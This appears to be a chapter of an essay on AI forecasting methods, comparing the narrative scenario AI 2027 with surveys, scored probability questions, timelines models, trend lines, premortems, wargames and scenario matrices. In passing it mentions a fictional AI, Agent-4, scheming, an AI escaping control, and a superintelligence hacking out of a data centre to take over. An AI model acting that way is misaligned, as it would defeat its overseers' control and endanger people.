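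### The date moves away and comes back

The year in the title has attracted more attention than any other claim. The authors' central estimates first moved away from that year and then back towards it, as this table shows.

| Published | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
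| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the events differ. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. It should come before AGI, so the delay between the first two rows is larger than it looks. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a harder milestone than an automated coder, so the change in the last row is also larger than it looks.

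During 2025, the authors moved their dates back because progress was slightly slower than they had expected and because they had rebuilt their timelines model, in which critics had found errors. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI by the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

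The sharpest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. If METR is right, the acceleration came five months earlier than in the story. In August, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

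All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its report, reached a similar view of the evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

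The authors published the new dates in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. The dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing development down much. Since August, the team has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its members hadn't agreed on whether to allow for government intervention. This change of question could explain some of the apparent shortening, but the authors give a new measurement as the main reason.

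The 2027 date is not a failed prediction. The evidence seemed to be moving away from it for most of the year after publication, but the authors now expect one of the story's main milestones in 2027. In the story, OpenBrain has Agent-4, the first AI that clearly meets their definition of a superhuman AI researcher, by September 2027.

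## Do surveys, probability questions and models avoid these distortions?

Since April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts several times without changing the date of any event in *AI 2027*. They could do this because they give their current views as medians and probabilities, which are much easier to revise than a plot. A non-narrative format also needs no characters, climax or ending. But someone still has to word the question, choose whom to ask and decide what to measure, and those choices can shift a forecast date by decades.

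### Every task or every occupation

An expert survey collects separate answers from many people instead of presenting one team's storyline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. In it, 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered a similar question about every occupation. Both questions asked when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines.

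| Machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the median forecast for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys produced similar gaps.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Respondents to the occupation questions also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. These concrete examples may have made automation seem further away, whereas a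 concrete detail in the conjunction experiments made an outcome seem more likely.

A second difference in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents, chosen at random, gave the probability of a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the years by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the first group's median was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. The wording therefore moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the 2022 survey. The change since 2022 was probably still real, because even the later of the two medians was earlier than that survey's combined figure.

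Survey answers also reflect the respondents' viewpoint. When Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that AI researchers had named as likely to be automated last, the most common category was computer and mathematical work. The researchers apparently thought that jobs like their own would be among the hardest to automate. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, coding and AI research are the first jobs to be automated. Both forecasts came from people who know this work well, so familiarity with a job doesn't always push forecasts in the same direction.

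### What a panel expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent views, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

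The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' figures imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that AGI arrives by 2050. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so without the condition their median is roughly 2057. Readers could easily overlook the condition and misread 2050, much as newspapers confused the mode with the median when they wrote about *AI 2027*, even though this forecast involves no story.

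The panel's definition of AGI also affects the date. It requires a commercial product, which makes the question easier to settle but means a system counts only once it is sold outside the lab. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, so Agent-4 wouldn't count as AGI, however capable it was. If companies hold back their strongest models, the panel's AGI will arrive later than the system that changes the world.

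The panel was too cautious on one near-term question. METR measures AI's time horizon, here the length of software task it can complete 80% of the time. This was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert also gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the average METR had found for 2019 to 2025, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' answer therefore implied a marked slowdown, which the recent data did little to support. The superforecasters' median, 2028, was closer to the trend.

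However, a survey can show a range of outcomes that a story has to leave out. Panel members also estimated how likely AI was to reach each of several levels of social impact by 2040. On average, experts gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture and 11% to one like that of the rise of humans. The remaining 30% went to smaller impacts. Both endings of *AI 2027* would belong near the top of that scale, so its readers see none of the futures that received most of the experts' probability.

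Survey results can change between rounds because different people answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) makes the broader point that aggregate forecasts can move even if no individual has changed their mind. To account for this, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered its question about social impact both times, nine months apart. The experts' expectations rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Someone comparing two storylines by different writers can't make this correction.

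### Questions with a checkable answer

A probability question asks how likely an event is to happen by a certain date and states in advance how someone will decide whether it did. Forecasters then get a score. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The rule rewards people for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that model weights will be stolen. Reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Reporting 90% to attract attention gives 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. A storyteller faces no such penalty for choosing the more gripping event and may gain readers by doing so.

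Scoring enough questions also makes it possible to compare forecasters. Metaculus has repeatedly given professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals led by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, 9 in the fourth, 18 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20 in the second. When that analysis appeared, the professionals still led individual AI systems on the site's leaderboard.

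Even these comparisons are noisy. The professionals' 9-point lead in late 2024 had a 95% confidence interval that ran from about 19 points in their favor to 1 point in the machines' favor. A whole quarter of scored questions left that much doubt, so it isn't surprising that eleven claims from *AI 2027* couldn't settle whether the plot had distorted the forecast. The results also come from questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about who can forecast the 2040s.

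Probability questions need checkable answers, so they are mostly limited to what outsiders can see. This excludes some of the most important events, which a story could still show. One example is the question "Will Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American model by the end of February 2027?" If the theft stays secret, whoever resolves the question will probably answer no, even though the theft happened. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore estimate the chance of a theft that becomes public. A question about Agent-4's scheming would be even harder to resolve, because it would need a definition of scheming and someone able to detect it.

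Separate questions also leave out the connections between events. A forecaster might give a theft a 20% chance, a leak 15% and a government takeover 10% without saying whether a theft would make a takeover more likely. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways, so a full forecast of how they interact needs 1,023 separate probabilities. A story follows one of those combinations and explains why each event leads to the next, which is an advantage over separate questions. Kokotajlo's insight about companies that fall behind and then call for regulation came from following such a sequence.

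Conditional questions can recover some of this by making the link between two events explicit, so that people can disagree about that link alone. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted acceleration and social effects under several hypothetical conditions. If a question's condition never occurs, though, nobody can score the answers to it.

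### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

A quantitative model states the connections between events as equations. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, with FutureSearch, 2025) forecasts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its computing power, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

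The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, which was 15 minutes in March 2025. In the central case, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated the required horizon at ten years on METR's kind of task, and Jurkovic estimated it at a month and a half. The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheaper and faster, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release. AI's growing contribution to research shortens the whole process.

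The computer runs this calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a range, and the results form a probability distribution for the date. The other method, which Lifland trusts more, starts when AI reaches roughly the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close each gap between doing well on that test and doing the real job. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the pace of 2024.

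| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

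With these inputs, the method gave a median date of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, they moved these dates to 2030, 2028 and 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz wrote that FutureSearch admired the others' work but expected the milestone later than they did.

The table shows where they disagree. FutureSearch's gaps add up to 32 months more than Lifland's, and 12 of those months come from the difficulty of working without tests or other supplied feedback. Someone who has watched AI agents work on vague instructions can form an opinion about that number, whereas a reader who thinks *AI 2027* moves too fast has no comparable estimate to assess.

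### A curve that always reaches infinity

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger and computational physicist titotal examined the model's code and thought it made a weak forecast look rigorous. The main target was a curve to which Lifland gave 45% of his probability and Jurkovic 40%. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + …, which equals 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

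The starting horizon doesn't appear in that formula, so the horizon of an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would become infinite on the same day as that of an AI that could manage 15 minutes. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. The speed-up is supposed to depend on what the AI can already do, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier and slower point on the same curve. The response also argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that only a curve of this general kind can reach infinity.

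The first answer deals with the nanosecond example fairly well. The second makes an accelerating curve reasonable but gives little support for the 10% figure. The date depends heavily on that number, and the original model allowed no uncertainty about it. Lifland later estimated from his own experience how much easier each doubling should become, and found that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

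Other criticisms concerned how the team presented the model. The write-up fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the code doesn't use that curve. The forecasters entered their own estimates of when AI would reach the required score, and Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those estimates. A graph in *AI 2027*, which Alexander and Kokotajlo also shared, showed a smooth accelerating line that the model hadn't produced. Lifland had meant the graph to give a rough idea of the model, and later agreed that it wasn't representative. A graph like this can make a model more convincing, as a vivid scene does for a story, because readers see a line passing through data and assume that the data produced it.

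titotal also drew six curves through roughly the same data, each with a plausible argument behind it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The *AI 2027* team liked this part of the critique. It defended publishing a model anyway, on the grounds that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

### How far the corrections moved the date

Lifland had already begun revising the model when the critique appeared. His update, dated May 2025 and made public in June, made the median 18 months later in the first method and 15 months later in the second. According to AI Futures Project, corrections to the model were also partly why he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July.

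One error that titotal's work exposed was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code could multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 3.06, instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing this alone moved the median by about nine months. Together, the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own moved Lifland's median in the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

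This is an embarrassing record for a model that had supported such a widely read forecast, but the model also made correction possible. A stranger found a mistake, and the team calculated its effect in months and changed the forecast. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader describes switching off the suspicious-looking accelerating curve by setting its probability to almost zero. Readers who distrust the 6–4 vote in the story can't change it and see how the ending would differ.

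### Did the story or the model come first?

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements, including the timelines model, turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". A reader could easily conclude from this that the model had produced the scenario's date.

The published model can't have led the team to choose 2027, because they had already settled on that year when they began writing in January 2024. The model's first method relies on a trend that METR published in March 2025, a month before the story appeared. But Kokotajlo has recalled that a crude version of the second method, the argument about gaps, was part of his original case for 2027.

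The story's year therefore came first, and both the story and the model grew out of views that Kokotajlo already held. The argument about gaps moved Kokotajlo's median a year past the story's date, which suggests that the team didn't build the model to justify the story. One team member estimated that the model had taken about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and thought that almost none of the scenario's later reviewers had looked at the model's write-up.

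A storyline's assumptions can also be part of a model's structure. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast what the leading company will build internally, the same viewpoint the story takes. They assume no catastrophe, serious supply disruption, government intervention or voluntary pause, which excludes most of the shocks that Harms found missing from the story. In their second method, they define each milestone as strictly harder than the one before, and AI speeds up progress to the next, much as a plot escalates. The accelerating curve also provides a kind of closure, because it has to reach infinity by a fixed date.

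Some of these assumptions are probably right. AI that helps with research should speed it up, and titotal reported that removing this effect from the original version of the second method moved Lifland's median four years later. The equations and the plot may also resemble each other only because the same people wrote both with the same beliefs. But then their agreement isn't independent confirmation, since both will be wrong if the leading company's rivals matter more than the team thought.

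### Straight lines

A trend report does less than a model. It measures something repeatedly, fits a line, and may extend that line slightly into the future. AI Futures Project admitted in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that its forecasts often begin this way, since "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

The start date of a trend line can matter as much to a forecast as any plot decision. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 onward. Going from 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.4 doublings. At the longer trend's rate, that would happen in autumn 2030, and at the shorter trend's rate, in December 2027. Forecasters can defend either trend, since the longer one has more data and the shorter one is more recent, so those who already favour an early or a late date can choose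 the trend that supports it.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can give forecasts of the same kind. Suppose the best score is 150 and has been rising by 15 points a year. Extending that trend gives a forecast of 165 a year from now.

This forecast has no hero, theft or vote. But a score of 165 doesn't show whether an AI can run a research programme, whether its maker will release it or whether people will lose their jobs. Someone has to add those claims, and the pressures of storytelling can return when they do. The index also mainly covers models that outsiders can test, so it could miss a large lead inside one company.

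A straight-line forecast leaves out turning points as reliably as a story includes them, so trends are a good guide only until something changes the rate of progress. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, a line fitted to the two previous years will predict too little progress, and *AI 2027*, which includes an acceleration in its plot, will have been closer.

### Which format is more accurate?

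The best evidence comes from comparing forecasts of the same events, but there are few such comparisons for AI. *AI 2027* and a group of survey respondents both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, but their forecasts were for different dates, and one benchmark isn't enough to show which method is more accurate. Tetlock's work offers more direct evidence. He found that political experts' probabilities became less accurate after they imagined detailed scenarios, but he didn't compare the accuracy of published stories with that of surveys.

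A fair test would give forecasters the same evidence and randomly assign half of them to write a dated story before estimating the probabilities of a fixed list of events. The other half would only estimate the probabilities. Besides benchmark scores, the list would need to include thefts, laws and votes, because a plot can influence those forecasts most. The events would also have to be in the future. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests of AI forecasters on past events are prone to error because information about the outcome leaks in. Human writers who already know how a year ended would be even harder to test.

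Agreement between formats can't replace such a test. The *AI 2027* team's models use METR's time horizon as an input, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about it, so a flaw in that measure could affect several forecasts that look independent. The *AI 2027* team has since added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up its users' work (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). This should reduce the problem.

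The ratings below are rough judgements of how strongly each format tends to produce each distortion. "Opposite" means the format tends to err in the other direction.

| Distortion | Dated narrative | Expert survey | Probability question | Quantitative model | Trend report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False precision | Strong: a month for every event | Moderate: one headline year | Weak, once scored | Strong: guessed inputs | Moderate: depends on the start date |
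| Small cast | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong: one leading company | Weak |
| Lab viewpoint | Strong | Moderate: depends who answers | Opposite: public events | Strong | Opposite: mostly public models |
| Turning point | Strong | Weak | Weak | Moderate: built-in acceleration | Opposite: misses breaks |
| Closure | Strong | Weak | Weak | Moderate: ends at a chosen milestone | Weak |
| Framing | Moderate | Strong: up to 69 years | Moderate: resolution rules | Moderate: choice of curve | Moderate: choice of measure |
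| Omitted interactions | Weak, but on one path | Strong | Strong, unless conditional | Moderate: only those in the equations | Strong |

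## Can a narrative forecast be written so that the story bends it less?

Writing events in order makes a forecaster ask what each event gives people a reason to do next, which answering separate probability questions does not. This is the best argument for narrative forecasting despite its distortions. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo gave three examples of ideas he had found this way.

While writing *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo considered what would follow once everyone was talking to chatbots. People would ask them about their feelings, companies might train them to give a dull official answer, and customers would then demand more personality. Another example is that trailing companies would have an incentive to call for regulation. His favourite example is the AI-designed lie detector. Two countries could use it to question both sets of leaders every day about whether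 they were cheating on a treaty, allowing agreements that neither side could otherwise trust.

The lie detector example came from a wargame, so it is better evidence for games than for writing. All three examples also rest on Kokotajlo's memory, and a list of questions such as "Who would want regulation in 2027, and why?" might have given him the same ideas. Still, his account is plausible, because someone estimating the probability of regulation has no particular reason to think about which companies are losing the race at that moment.

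These ideas can be stated without a plot. A forecaster can give a probability to "If one company pulls well ahead, its rivals will call for regulation" without choosing a date, inventing a company like OpenBrain or writing an ending. A team could write a full story to find such links between events, then publish the links as the forecast and the story as an illustration. That would keep most of the benefit of writing the story and give readers less reason to believe the invented details.

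### A pause nobody could verify

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that anyone with a proposal for handling advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which it helps. Many proposals fail this test because the writer has to say what happens next. The post quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asked what America would do with a one-year lead if it beat China to AGI. America could hack Chinese projects, license the technology to China, or just enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up, and the goal of winning doesn't determine which of these it would do.

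The team found a similar gap in its own draft. In the story, America and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check that neither side was cheating, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added an earlier programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification".

Because the team was writing a recommendation, this was a real correction. The team says its policy priorities changed as a result, and a government that wants the option of a pause now knows it has to start work on verification well beforehand.

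The same repair in a forecast would mostly help the plot. Suppose a forecaster gives a pause a 40% chance without having thought about verification, and then realises that a pause can't happen without new verification technology. If there is a 30% chance that governments start a programme to develop it, a 50% chance that the programme delivers in time, and a 40% chance of a pause if it does, the chance of a pause is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. The forecaster should therefore lower the estimate from 40% to 6%, even though adding the programme makes the story more coherent and probably more convincing. Writers who repair a forecast in this way should also publish the event's new, lower probability.

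### When everyone follows their incentives

The post also recommends asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Asking this would probably have revealed two weak points in *AI 2027*: the rivals' willingness to hand over their chips and Agent-4's inaction before the vote.

A reader objected on AI Futures Project's blog that the test fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The reply was that the test is only a sanity check. A plan can depend on a president behaving irrationally if it includes an argument that he probably will, and in the way the plan requires.

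That is reasonable for a plan, but the test could make a forecast more like fiction, where, as Hanson noted, people's motives are unusually clear. A writer who checks every actor for missed opportunities will tend to remove inertia and blunders, which are common in real governments. The post allows for ignorance and failures of coordination if the writer makes them explicit, but giving an official a motive is easier than explaining why the official did nothing.

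### Assuming that it has already happened

Every event in a story happens, so the writer has to explain how it came about instead of judging whether it will happen. In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied how this shift affects people's explanations. According to Collins's *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The certainty, rather than the past tense, caused the increase. *The pre-mortem*, a short guide to the technique, adds that more of the reasons were concrete and specific.

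The study is often misreported. The researchers counted the reasons people gave but never assessed whether they were any good. Yet Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the premortem (in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why), wrote in 2007 that the method improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%.

The extra reasons can help a forecaster but can also mislead them. Someone who has thought of eight ways for spies to steal Agent-2 may understand the danger better than someone who has thought of six, but may also think the theft more likely just because it is now easier to explain. One remedy, which doesn't require a plot, is to explain both outcomes. The forecaster first assumes that China stole the weights by February 2027 and explains how, then assumes that nobody stole anything important and explains why not.

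There is some evidence that the method improves quality as well as quantity. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, gave 64 professional planners two simulated business tasks, with one scenario set in the future and the other told as if it had already happened. The planners wrote more planning statements for the second scenario, and raters scored those plans higher overall. However, some planners used the technique much better than others, and a better plan isn't the same as a more accurate forecast.

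An experiment that Collins describes comes closer to testing accuracy. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious problems its managers had missed. Teams that imagined the project had failed were better at finding those problems than teams that brainstormed. They also found more risks that an expert panel rated as both creative and plausible.

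Forecasters writing an AI narrative could run a premortem, in which they imagine that it is 2028 and their story has turned out badly wrong. This might not help much. The thesis *Improving Planning* reports that premortems produced more reasons than a worst-case exercise in an experiment with 82 people, but not in another with 72. Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but made people's explanations more self-serving. Forecasters might blame a war or a foolish government for their failed prediction and overlook a mistake in their own model.

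### Writing backwards

The order in which people imagine events also affects the dates they give. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, ran four experiments in which people planned a task either forwards from the present or backwards from its completion. In the first, 232 students imagined at 2 p.m. that they had a dinner date at 8 p.m., planned their preparations in half-hour steps, and predicted when they would be ready. In all four experiments, people who planned backwards predicted later completion times. In the last, the researchers also recorded when people finished, and those who planned backwards had made less optimistic predictions.

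Wiese and colleagues suggest that working backwards interrupts the smooth story people tell themselves and makes them notice obstacles. They also cite earlier research in which asking people for a detailed, concrete plan sometimes made their predictions more optimistic. Both points fit Harms's complaint that *AI 2027*, which its authors wrote forwards, was unrealistically smooth.

The experiments concerned people's own tasks, which they wanted to finish, so the result may not apply to forecasts of what companies and governments will do. Writing backwards also requires choosing an ending first, which was Michaels's objection to many war scenarios. A forecaster could avoid this problem by using the method only to check a date. For example, they could start from Agent-4 in September 2027, list everything that must have happened by then, and see whether there is enough time for it.

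### Probabilities and marked guesses

AI Futures Project concedes that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are confident about. This is partly a problem of style, because "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" is an awkward sentence. But the number could go in the margin. Suppose a theft has a 60% chance, a leak has a 50% chance after a theft, and a vote has a 40% chance after both. The margin would show the probability of the whole story so far, which would fall from 60% at the theft to 30% at the leak and 12% at the vote.

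Printing these numbers would also affect the writing, because an author who had to put a low number beside a leak would need a reason for choosing it over a more likely event. Later events could help show whether the author's probabilities were any good. The numbers wouldn't correct a cast that is too small, though, because nobody gives a probability to an event they haven't thought of.

The authors have no useful probability to give for some details. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was "super uncertain" about Vance's win in 2028 and that nobody should read much into it. Agent-4's goals were also a guess, but a far more important one. Labeling both only as guesses would hide that difference. Readers need to know how sure the authors are of each detail and how much of the story would change if it were wrong.

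The team recommends footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements for this purpose. *AI 2027* had all three, yet many readers missed its footnote saying that the authors' median dates were later than the story's. The most important notes should therefore be in the main text, even if they interrupt the story.

### Stopping before the end

A forecaster who stops when the evidence runs out, as Kokotajlo did in 2021, doesn't have to invent an ending and feels no pressure to make earlier events lead up to one.

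A forecast that stops early can miss problems that a writer notices only when trying to reach a particular ending. The AI Futures Project noticed the missing verification technology because it wanted its characters to agree on a pause. Stopping early would also be an odd choice for a team that thinks AI may kill everyone, because the forecast would leave out the team's main warning.

A team could instead write the whole story for its own use but publish dated events only for the years its evidence covers. It could give conditional probabilities for later outcomes, such as the chance of human extinction within five years of an AI like Agent-4 escaping control. Readers would still get the warning without a specific month, but fewer people would probably read the forecast.

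### Several stories from one beginning

Kokotajlo hopes that many writers will eventually produce a tree of scenarios, which would make it harder to mistake any one of them for a certainty. In 2025 his team was planning two more branches of *AI 2027* that would split from the main story before the existing fork. An early branch is more useful than a third outcome for the October vote, because it can change things that both published endings share, such as OpenBrain's lead.

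He also described workshops in which participants had three hours to write a scenario. The organisers taped the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast AI developed in them, and the participants compared them. Two people who disagree about 2035 may find that their stories match until 2028 and then diverge over a single event. They can argue about that event and later see who was right.

More stories won't correct a bias in which stories get attention. The team held a scenario contest that drew about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. Kokotajlo said he would mark one entry down for plausibility because everything stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. His judgement may have been fair, but the entry resembles the kind of future Bostrom thought people underrate, a disaster without any build-up. A team could reduce this problem by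 listing mutually exclusive branches, giving them probabilities that add up to no more than 100%, and choosing which to write by a lottery weighted by those probabilities. It would then write about dull futures roughly in proportion to how likely it thought they were.

### What a game changes

In a tabletop exercise, no single author controls what happens. AI Futures Project argues that this produces stories roughly in equilibrium, because each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role. The person playing China has no reason to let treaty talks fail just to keep a race in the plot. Players can therefore remove a turning point that a writer would have kept, and they can also suggest ideas such as the lie detector.

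The organisers still choose the roles, and an institution without a player can't do much. If a game has players only for one lab, the White House, China and the AI, the story will be about those four whatever the players decide. Another reader of the team's blog made a similar point, that scenarios in general rest on unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who can overrule them. In a game, the organisers build these assumptions into the rules before anyone starts playing.

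Time limits also lead games to favour actors who can do something dramatic at once. If players have four hours to cover two years, each month gets ten minutes. A court case that takes 18 months would last for three hours of play, so hardly anyone would start one, whereas a player can steal a model just by announcing it. The organisers could partly correct for this by rolling dice to decide the outcomes of slow processes, using probabilities set in advance. They would also have to give some players roles with the power to stop a lab.

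### Five scenarios from nine switches

A more systematic method is to choose combinations of conditions first and write the stories afterwards. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 factors that might shape AI's development and reduced them to nine yes-or-no conditions. These were economically useful agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, reliable alignment, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open models, an escalating US–China rivalry, and an international safety agreement.

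Nine such conditions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. Staff at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) looked at pairs and triplets of conditions and discarded any they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, each with stated assumptions and two possible endings.

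This method makes room for futures that a storyteller might well skip. In one ending, called "A bright winter", a leading company uses five times more computing power than any public model had needed and gets only modest improvements. AI stocks crash, but people keep using the systems they already have, and by 2029 AI is just another tool. This ending has little drama, but it covers a possibility that neither ending of *AI 2027* includes.

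Screening has a large effect on which futures survive, since rejecting one pair of settings removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. CFG rejected an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as a security priority. It defined automated AI research as AI making research at least three times faster. *AI 2027* seems to disagree, since its China starts to nationalise AI research when OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only 50% faster.

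CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That choice is sensible for a planning exercise, but in a forecast it goes against Bostrom's advice because it excludes a future for being uneventful. Although CFG is open about the omission, it assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, so readers can't tell how probable the omitted futures are.

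Choosing the nine conditions is also like choosing a cast of characters. CFG treated job losses as a consequence of other factors, and a public backlash or a crisis over Taiwan as possible causes of those factors, so it made none of them a separate condition. Most of the nine concern what AI can do or how developers and governments compete. The viewpoint is therefore wider than a single lab's, but still fairly close to the people who build and regulate AI.

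CFG's staff had expected the arms race to lead to acute conflict, but some of their 20 outside experts thought the countries might act more cautiously and remain in a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. The public record of *AI 2027* shows no similar case of reviewers adding a less eventful future.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's GO-Science, uses a similar method to combine six uncertainties into five narratives. The narratives leave out any new British government policy so that officials can use them to test possible policies. They aren't forecasts of what will happen in Britain, because the government will presumably introduce new policies.

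### Checking climate storylines for consistency

Climate researchers have tested whether a more mechanical check finds futures that storytellers miss. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios built around four main storylines about population, wealth, technology and energy. Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler examined these scenarios with cross-impact balance analysis in *Improving Environmental Change Research with Systematic Techniques for Qualitative Scenarios* (2012).

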